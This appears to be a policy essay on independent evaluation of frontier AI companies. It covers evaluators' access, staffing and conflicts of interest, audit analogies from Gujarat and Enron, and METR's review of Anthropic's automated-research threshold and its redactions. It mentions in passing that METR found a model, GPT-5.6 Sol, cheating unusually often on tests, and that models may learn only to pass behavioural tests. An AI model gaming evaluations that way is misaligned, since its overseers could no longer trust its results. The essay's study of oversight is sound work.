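Fear of leaks justifies supervised devices, some secrecy about architecture, and the removal of particular details from a public report. It is a much weaker reason for a company to choose whom an evaluator interviews, since the evaluator could sign the same confidentiality agreement regardless of whom they interview. It also doesn't justify stopping evaluators from revealing that a redaction exists, because a rival would learn almost nothing from a note that two paragraphs about monitoring are missing.

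### Whether six people are enough

People in the field have long disagreed about whether evaluators lack access or ability. In an online discussion in 2024, an Anthropic employee wrote that no third party at the time could properly audit the company's commitments, and called the idea "a fabricated option". The employee pointed out that METR itself disclaimed the role, as it had in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. A critic replied that METR had also complained of poor access and non-disclosure agreements, and that Anthropic could fix both. In a related exchange, someone from METR conceded that METR was short of staff and couldn't promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading company. But they said companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck, especially for lighter work such as commenting on a draft policy.

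Events since then mostly support METR's side. Once Anthropic offered employee-like access, METR had six people in place within about a month. The Anthropic employee still had a point, because nobody has yet shown that an outside team can audit a whole company. Staff numbers may now limit evaluators more than access does.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and draw on decades of experience. METR's six people have to keep up with an employee's volume of documents while designing their own tests, so some things will go unreviewed. Krell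 still thinks the arrangement is better than none, and wants the team to grow as models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was much more enthusiastic and hoped the practice would become standard.

Krell is probably right that six people can't examine everything, but how much this matters depends on what they are looking for. Suppose they can read a tenth of the relevant records, chosen at random. If a bad practice has left traces in 30 records, they have about a 96% chance of reading at least one. If the only evidence is a single email, the chance is 10%. Experienced evaluators will do better by following up suspicions and asking staff where to look, provided they can choose the records and the staff themselves.

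Six people is also a lot by recent standards. Apollo's team at OpenAI will put in about two years of working time over its four months, while the summer pilot had two people for three weeks. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had even less time. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Embedded teams will be tempted to use agents in the same way, and will need to leave enough time to check their output.

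## What makes an evaluator independent?

An evaluator is independent to the extent that it would search as hard and publish as much when the results would embarrass the company as when they wouldn't. Even an evaluator with enough people and full access could go easy on a company. Several kinds of ties can weaken independence, and removing one may not address another. For example, an evaluator may refuse a company's money but have employees with close friends who work there.

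### Ties that can bend a finding

Fees are the most obvious tie between an evaluator and a company. Suppose a company's monitoring misses a fifth of an evaluator's test attacks. If the evaluator hopes for another contract, it may write only that the monitoring "has room for improvement", which is true but gives readers much less information. Companies and evaluators usually rule out fees that depend on the result, and OpenAI says it never pays on that basis. Brundage and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because an evaluator may still expect future work or access to depend on favourable findings.

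An evaluator who owns shares in an AI company has a stake in its success. Someone who holds $500,000 in shares loses $50,000 if a damaging report lowers the price by a tenth. Many experts on advanced AI own shares in these companies, often because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding them directly and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce real or apparent conflicts of interest. She had also signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI when she left, but later received legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable.

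Companies also give evaluators free computing credits, which are valuable because long tests of leading models are expensive. An evaluator that relies on these credits has a reason not to annoy the company, but a donor could pay for the computing instead. Only the company can provide access to its unreleased models, so it has influence over any evaluator that hopes to be invited to test them again, even one that takes nothing else from it.

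After assessing four companies in early 2026, METR wrote that its need for good working relationships with them had affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It had let companies withdraw silently, set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It had also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A careful editor might have cut those claims anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions. But all these choices favoured the companies, and an evaluator that didn't need to work with them again might have made some of them differently.

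A company's choice of evaluator can distort the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five groups are qualified to judge whether a model's written reasoning is a reliable guide to its behaviour, and two of them generally think it is. A company that hires one of those two will probably get a favourable report that the evaluator sincerely believes. Over time, evaluators may also notice that a reputation for severity loses them work. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI picked four good groups in November, so the problem so far seems to be that companies can choose their evaluators, rather than which ones they have chosen.

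Evaluators who used to work at an AI company may have to judge former colleagues' decisions, and those who hope to work there have a reason not to make enemies. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* compares the flow of outside experts into AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they police. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical salary of an American professor of economics, philosophy or political science.

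Friendships can affect an evaluator's independence as much as money can. According to NPR, METR disclosed that some of the people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR also works from a shared research centre, Constellation, that hosts some of those companies' staff. Evaluators may accept an explanation from a friend that they would check if it came from a stranger. But a friend may also mention a problem that a stranger would keep quiet about.

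### The trial in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from industrial pollution. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year trial of a different arrangement, which they ran with the state's regulator.

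The trial included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees per audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. They had independent engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits.
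4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, often just within it. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely, which would bring the rate down to about 6%. Plants under the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual spread of readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

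Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Comparing each firm's work under the two systems gave much the same result, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. The same firms behaved differently when the plant no longer chose and paid them and someone might repeat their readings.

The old system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. Yet the usual price of an audit was lower than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably never took them.

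The researchers tested the four changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but they expect the changes to work best together. Higher fees, for instance, do little if a plant can pay its auditor on the side and nobody repeats the readings.

An AI evaluator has a reason to please a company that chooses and pays it. A second team could repeat part of the evaluator's work, for example by rerunning a random fifth of the tests or comparing a fresh sample of access logs with the approvals. An evaluator that expected these checks would be less likely to cut corners.

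Other features of the Gujarat trial don't apply to AI evaluation. Two teams that measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two honest experts can disagree about whether a model would hide dangerous goals. Paying them for agreement would only encourage both to give the conventional answer. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas the White House Accord covers six companies, and few groups can evaluate any of them.

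The regulator in Gujarat could also order a seriously polluting plant's electricity cut off, which is probably why more truthful reports led to less pollution. Under the Accord, a bad report carries no penalty. Some of Gujarat's auditors also seem to have invented their readings, whereas AI evaluators are more likely to soften a sentence or leave a question unasked. Repeating a random share of their tests would not catch many of these omissions and softened findings.

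### Enron and the reform that followed

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work, so a partner who challenged the accounts risked losing both.

In 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts the other services that an audit firm may sell to a company it audits. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates those firms and can fine them.

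After the reform, companies still choose and pay their auditors, though a committee of the board now does this instead of management. Three former heads of the US financial regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

A similar problem has appeared in credit ratings when the company being rated pays the agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. This is what one would expect if the fees caused the difference, but it doesn't prove that they did.

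### How evaluators are paid now

Accenture's position is the closest to Andersen's. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already had a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses, under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. American rules generally bar financial auditors from direct business relationships with their clients, so an accounting firm with a similar partnership probably could not audit Anthropic's accounts.

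| Evaluator | Payment from the companies it assesses | Other ties | Stated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No fees, but free access to models and a lot of free computing | Shared offices and close personal relationships with company staff | No donations from staff of leading AI companies, and disclosure of conflicts it can't remove |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for a fair market fee | Relies on companies for access to unreleased models | No fees that depend on results, and no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates |
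| Accenture | Anthropic pays for its evaluation work | Joint business group with Anthropic | None in the press releases that announced the work, according to NPR |

METR depends on donors and lists The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute among them. It also gets a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies, which is stricter than its earlier policy. Barnes once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half its funding.

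Apollo Research takes the opposite view on payment, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid a fair price for their work, at least until the field finds a better mechanism. Apollo also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or computing credits, and some decline.

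Apollo has a point, because a field that relies on donations can grow only as fast as donors allow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. But fees can make an evaluator dependent on a few clients. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees typically counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. An evaluator whose only clients were the six companies in the Accord would get about 17% of its fees from each if it did equal amounts of work for them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, though evaluators could also look for clients elsewhere.

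An evaluator can also have a product to promote. Goodfire is using its own analysis platform in its work at OpenAI, which includes monitoring training. If OpenAI came to rely on that platform, Goodfire could hardly give an independent opinion on how well OpenAI monitors training, because it would be judging its own product.

### The charge about effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Critics object that the movement has links to both Anthropic and the groups that evaluate the company.

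Substack writer Kevin Bass questioned METR's independence from Anthropic in a September 2026 post that drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and self-described effective altruist, had moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025. The stake could have been worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Bass claims that it helps fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that both organisations support METR. If so, METR would be reviewing a company whose success made METR's funders wealthier.

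Protos did not check the claim, and the published evidence does not establish the last link. METR's list of supporters, which is incomplete, includes neither organisation, but it does include other funders close to the movement, such as Longview Philanthropy. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Neither reply rules out indirect support, because a foundation that holds valuable shares can give away more of its other money.

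The personal links are easier to establish. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and had earlier worked with METR on the idea behind it. He co-founded Coefficient Giving and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister.

Links like these could bias findings in either direction. An evaluator who regards Anthropic as the most careful of the leading companies may want it to stay ahead and give it the benefit of the doubt. One who has worried about AI catastrophe for years may see danger in an ambiguous result. METR's record doesn't clearly show either bias. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but disputed parts of the company's argument. It found an unusual amount of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol but still judged the model below OpenAI's threshold. Comparing how METR treats Anthropic with how it treats other companies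 would be a better test, but METR's reluctance to invite comparisons makes this difficult.

Many evaluators share this outlook partly for an innocent reason. People who feared a catastrophe were willing to test models for dangerous abilities when few others cared, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary is unlikely to spend a career looking for it. Agreeing with a company's founders about a risk is also different from having a financial stake in the company.

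A shared outlook does more harm when several evaluators are supposed to check one another. If three evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a problem, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss it is less than 3%. If they would all miss it because they share a mistaken assumption, the chance is still 30%. Adding evaluators with other backgrounds, such as bank examiners, would make a shared mistake less likely, but they may have other conflicts of interest. Accenture, for example, has no obvious link to effective altruism, but its commercial ties to Anthropic are much closer than METR's.

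### What the remedies would cost

Assigning evaluators at random would prevent a company from choosing a lenient one. Someone would need the authority to impose the assignment, which would probably require a new law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that legislation should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because companies can now almost dictate the terms.

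Random assignment would also waste experience, since a team that has spent months learning a company's systems will notice things that a newcomer would miss. A regulator could instead choose an evaluator from a list, taking skills into account, but companies might then lobby the regulator. Under either system, a company could withhold information, and every evaluator on the list might have the same blind spot.

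Companies could start pooled funding without waiting for a law. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund that leading companies would pay into, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. A levy of only 0.01% on Anthropic's revenue, at its August pace, would raise $6.5 million a year, enough for six AAL-2 audits at the lowest cost estimate. A fund would make it harder for one company to cut off a critic's income. But the Frontier Model Forum represents the companies, so they could still cut off a critic together unless somebody else decided who got the money. Each company would also still control access to its models.

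Brundage and colleagues suggested that insurers, regulators or business customers could pay for audits instead. Insurers have a strong interest in accurate assessments of losses they would have to cover, but much less reason to care about a disaster so large that it would bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues called for progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026. The Accord instead has each company hire its own auditor by that date.

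Cooling-off periods make people wait, perhaps for a year or two, before moving between a company and an evaluator. They would reduce an already small supply of experts. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time at the specialist groups and government institutes that evaluate advanced AI. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

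Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Former employees could be required to wait before auditing a company, but their friendships there would usually last longer than the waiting period. One compromise is to let a recent employee do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor but not lead the audit. The waiting period should also apply to evaluators who leave to work for a company, because the hope of a future salary may affect their judgement more than a past one.

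Disclosure is much easier. The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, gives the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR's page names many donors but gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much money METR would lose if one of them left. Publishing the amounts might put off donors who value privacy, but it would help to settle the argument about Moskovitz's money. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict. A reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at the company still can't tell which sentences in the evaluator's report, if any, the friendship changed.

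Accreditation would require evaluators to meet minimum standards of skill and independence. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers, with endorsements for particular specialities. The process might be expensive for small evaluators, and written standards could soon become outdated. Accreditation should keep out incompetent firms, but certified auditors in Gujarat filed false reports because they had a financial incentive to please their clients.

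A body that oversees auditors could also inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues recommend an equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), with standards that the government approves and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could pay higher salaries than the government does, and many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. An audit could be inspected by giving a second team the same access and having it repeat the work. If a repeat costs as much as the original, repeating one audit in five would add 20% to total audit costs. Repeating audits would also expose companies' secrets to more people and take up the time of scarce experts. Companies could still choose and pay their auditors, as they do under the PCAOB.

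None of these remedies would stop a company from refusing to let a critical evaluator back in, unless a law required it to grant access. Without such a law, a long contract would help. A company could promise an evaluator three years of access and agree to end it early only for a breach of confidentiality or security. The evaluator could then publish a harsh report in the first year without losing its access in the second. It might still become more cautious as renewal approached. A single, non-renewable term would be safer, though the company would have to train a new team every three years.

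## What did METR find when it checked Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research?

METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about automated AI research in May and November 2026. For the second review, it also spent eleven weeks measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR called its access to the company's data unprecedented, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence before the results were published.

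### What the threshold measures

Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI has automated research, and seems likely to increase further. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the doubling as two years of progress in one. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors.

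METR calls this an early-warning threshold, and a company could cross it while its models still posed little risk of catastrophe. The danger is that each model speeds up work on the next, leaving less time to check that any of them is safe. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

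Anthropic's published R&D Automation Index bears on the first condition. It grades research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. By August 2026, Claude had reached AL4 on 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction, with a person overseeing it. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area, so Anthropic was still some way from replacing its researchers.

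Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that "twice as fast" in the second condition means twice as fast as progress used to be, not twice as fast as it would be now without AI's help.

To measure the pace, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The calculation compares how fast the scores rose in two periods:

acceleration = growth in score per year after a given date / growth in score per year before it.

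METR divided its two periods at October 2025. If scores rose by a hypothetical 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9.

### A survey that could not show much

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models, so the argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim.

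METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. The sample size matters because even if 15 randomly chosen employees all answer "no" to a question, as many as 18% of all staff could still think the answer is "yes".

Coarse answer options are a bigger problem for this threshold. Suppose a survey question is whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Someone who works 80% faster with the model's help and someone who finds it useless can both truthfully answer "no". METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's whole argument, which was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it fully automated any of it.

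METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer questions like these accurately. A larger survey would not fix that, so METR recommended that Anthropic also report other kinds of evidence, especially measures that would give earlier warning of progress. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The error hardly changes the numbers, but it suggests that nobody had carefully checked a very short table.

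METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. The tests are much better evidence than the lack of reports, which suggests that customers had not automated a whole field but is little help in judging whether research inside Anthropic was getting faster.

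Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR reviewed the expected changes and still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic had stopped arguing that AI made little difference to its research. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version of its new risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

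METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

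The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic had a reason to think the true figure was lower. But readers couldn't tell from it whether a company was at 1.3 and might have more time, or was at 1.97 and should be getting its next safeguards ready. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

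METR published its review of this section of the August report on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed about how close the company was to the threshold, but METR did not find that Anthropic had broken a promise. Anthropic's policy allows it to cross the threshold, and a breach would depend on what it did or failed to do afterward.

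### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

The review came out alongside a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, so the study took a little over half a year of work for one person.

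METR held about 15 interviews with important staff. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects agreed in advance, but left out the most sensitive ones. Long passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* list the data METR received, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers;
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models and how much computing power it used;
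- staff numbers, and which people the company credited with particular advances;
- surveys of how much faster each team thought AI made it;
- the amount of code staff produced and the amount the company spent running AI agents;
- internal documents about research that AI had done by itself.

In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew the most at the company about measuring the speed-up. This must have saved a lot of time, but it also meant that METR learned to interpret the data partly from employees of the company it was assessing. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it could not run its own tests to check their scores.

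Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR placed each model on its timeline by the date on which most of Anthropic's staff could use it. The records of these models were especially valuable because they made a lasting change in Anthropic's pace look more likely. With only the public models, someone could reasonably have argued that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace.

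### About twice as fast, with a wide margin

METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A rough calculation from that interval gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was above two.

Anthropic had published lower figures in its system cards, the documents in which a company describes a model and its testing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the one in Claude Haiku 5.5's card because METR included newer, unreleased models.

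| Source | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Less than 2 |
| August risk report, private version | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's study | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions used to combine many benchmark results into one number. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

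The estimate was 1.4 with models from all developers included. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR therefore considered all the evidence, not just the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Some of their colleagues disagreed.

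The result was higher than many people had expected. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team's low expectations make it less likely that METR found a substantial speed-up because it expected one, although its staff could still have misread the evidence Anthropic gave them.

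### From better scores to faster research

Benchmark scores can rise faster without research getting faster. The company might buy much more computing power, hire more people, acquire better data, make a single lucky discovery, or put more effort into the kind of task that benchmarks contain. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute more quickly than before, but it had more trouble separating the other causes.

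One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now tried far more of them. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's researchers did not agree on a figure.

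The 80% figure matters because "twice as fast" can mean twice the earlier pace or twice the pace there would have been without AI's recent help. In the earlier illustration, the yearly rise in scores went from 10 points to 19. If AI was responsible for 80% of the extra 9 points, scores would have risen by 11.8 points a year without that contribution. Progress would then be 1.9 times as fast as it used to be, but only about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without the recent help from AI. A company could truthfully report either number, but Anthropic's threshold uses only the first.

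An unusually slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 would also inflate the result. If the company's normal pace was 12 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would mean an acceleration of 1.6. METR gives this as one reason its estimate may be too high. Another is that the index focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and better scores on those tasks don't show that a model has become better at deciding which experiment to run next.

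Some errors could instead make the acceleration look smaller than it was. Improvements usually get harder to find, so researchers might run experiments three times as fast but raise the scores only twice as fast. In its summary of the study, METR explains that it had thought a large acceleration unlikely because of this growing difficulty and because progress depends so much on computing power. It also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

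Staff impressions are an even poorer guide than benchmarks. In informal Slack polls in October, employees voting with emoji said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company would not be making progress 12 times as fast.

Suppose a project takes five weeks of staff work and five weeks of waiting for training runs. If the staff work becomes 12 times as fast, it takes about two days. The training runs still take five weeks, so the whole project is less than twice as fast.

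People can also mean different things by such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive. On one straightforward reading, AI would have to help as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely. Someone who only writes code four times as fast gains much less, because their meetings still take as long as before.

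The threshold also requires progress to seem likely to accelerate further, and METR had less evidence for this. It saw no evidence that limits on computing power, data or new methods would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident that it had found the important ones. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting people and not yet making major contributions on its own, although there were signs that this would soon change.

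### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR could freely state its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. By contrast, Anthropic can redact the findings of METR's embedded evaluators only in narrowly defined categories.

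Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions cover the analysis of what might limit further progress, a detailed description of the data, and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but the table has gaps because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

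Readers can therefore check METR's benchmark evidence, but that evidence is consistent with any figure from 1.1 to 2.9. They can't check most of the evidence that led METR to settle on about two. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. Another team might have concluded from the same records that the acceleration was mostly due to hiring.

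Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details they covered were commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still weighing it.

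The roadmap argument is a good reason to hide *how* Anthropic sped up its research, but a less convincing reason to hide *how much*. If a new training method had saved months of work, publishing it would help every rival, including the careless ones. But in August, the company could have disclosed that its central estimate was just below two and that the true figure might be higher, without helping anybody train a model. News of a rival's speed might encourage other companies to race, but Anthropic had already announced that its research was significantly faster, and in November it allowed METR to publish an estimate of about two.

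Anthropic also had a commercial interest in redacting the material, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The redactions may still have been justified, but readers can't judge whether each one protected the public or only the company. METR saw what was missing and could have said which redactions it considered excessive, but it only recorded Anthropic's reason, without endorsing it.

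Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He also suggested that the US Congress should want to see the full version and could subpoena it.

### Cotra's case for public evidence

Six weeks before the study came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued for much more openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which gives her own views. Her starting point is that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for the kind of checking people expect of auditors. Companies rarely make claims precise enough to confirm or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Good results on behavioural tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

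Cotra thinks outside investigators should therefore spend less effort on verifying companies' claims and more on producing evidence, as scientists do. They should publish as much of that evidence as they can. Other researchers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could make their own judgements on the difficult questions. She expects three benefits:

1. Companies could learn from one another's safety practices. Competitors find it hard to share details privately, for legal and social reasons, so they mostly learn from what others publish.
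2. Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but have much less to gain from going faster.
3. Outsiders could judge the evaluators, and notice when a company had chosen a lenient or incompetent one.

She accepts that perfect openness is impossible. In their report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, she and her colleagues explained their methods but did not publish their code or the instructions they gave to AI agents.

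METR says its study of Anthropic did not achieve this kind of transparency. The case also exposes a tension in the argument, because Cotra wants companies to read about each other's work in enough detail to copy it, and McCandlish fears that copying. They can both be right, because they are mostly talking about different information. Everyone is safer if a rival copies a better way to monitor AI agents, but the danger may arrive sooner if it copies a faster way to train them. Cotra's first benefit is therefore a strong reason to publish evidence about safeguards, but a weak reason to publish what caused a speed-up.

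METR's most important judgements in this case were the 80% share and the view that nothing would soon slow progress down. Few people outside METR and Anthropic can tell whether those judgements were sound. A second group could read the full report in confidence and publish whether it agreed. This would reveal very little to rivals, and readers would no longer depend on one team's judgement.

### Anthropic's answer

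After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought the matter was fairly clear and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

Anthropic moved towards the same position in documents for investors. Zinner reports that in one version of the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next version, filed on 10 November, it declared the threshold met, partly because of what it expected from future models.

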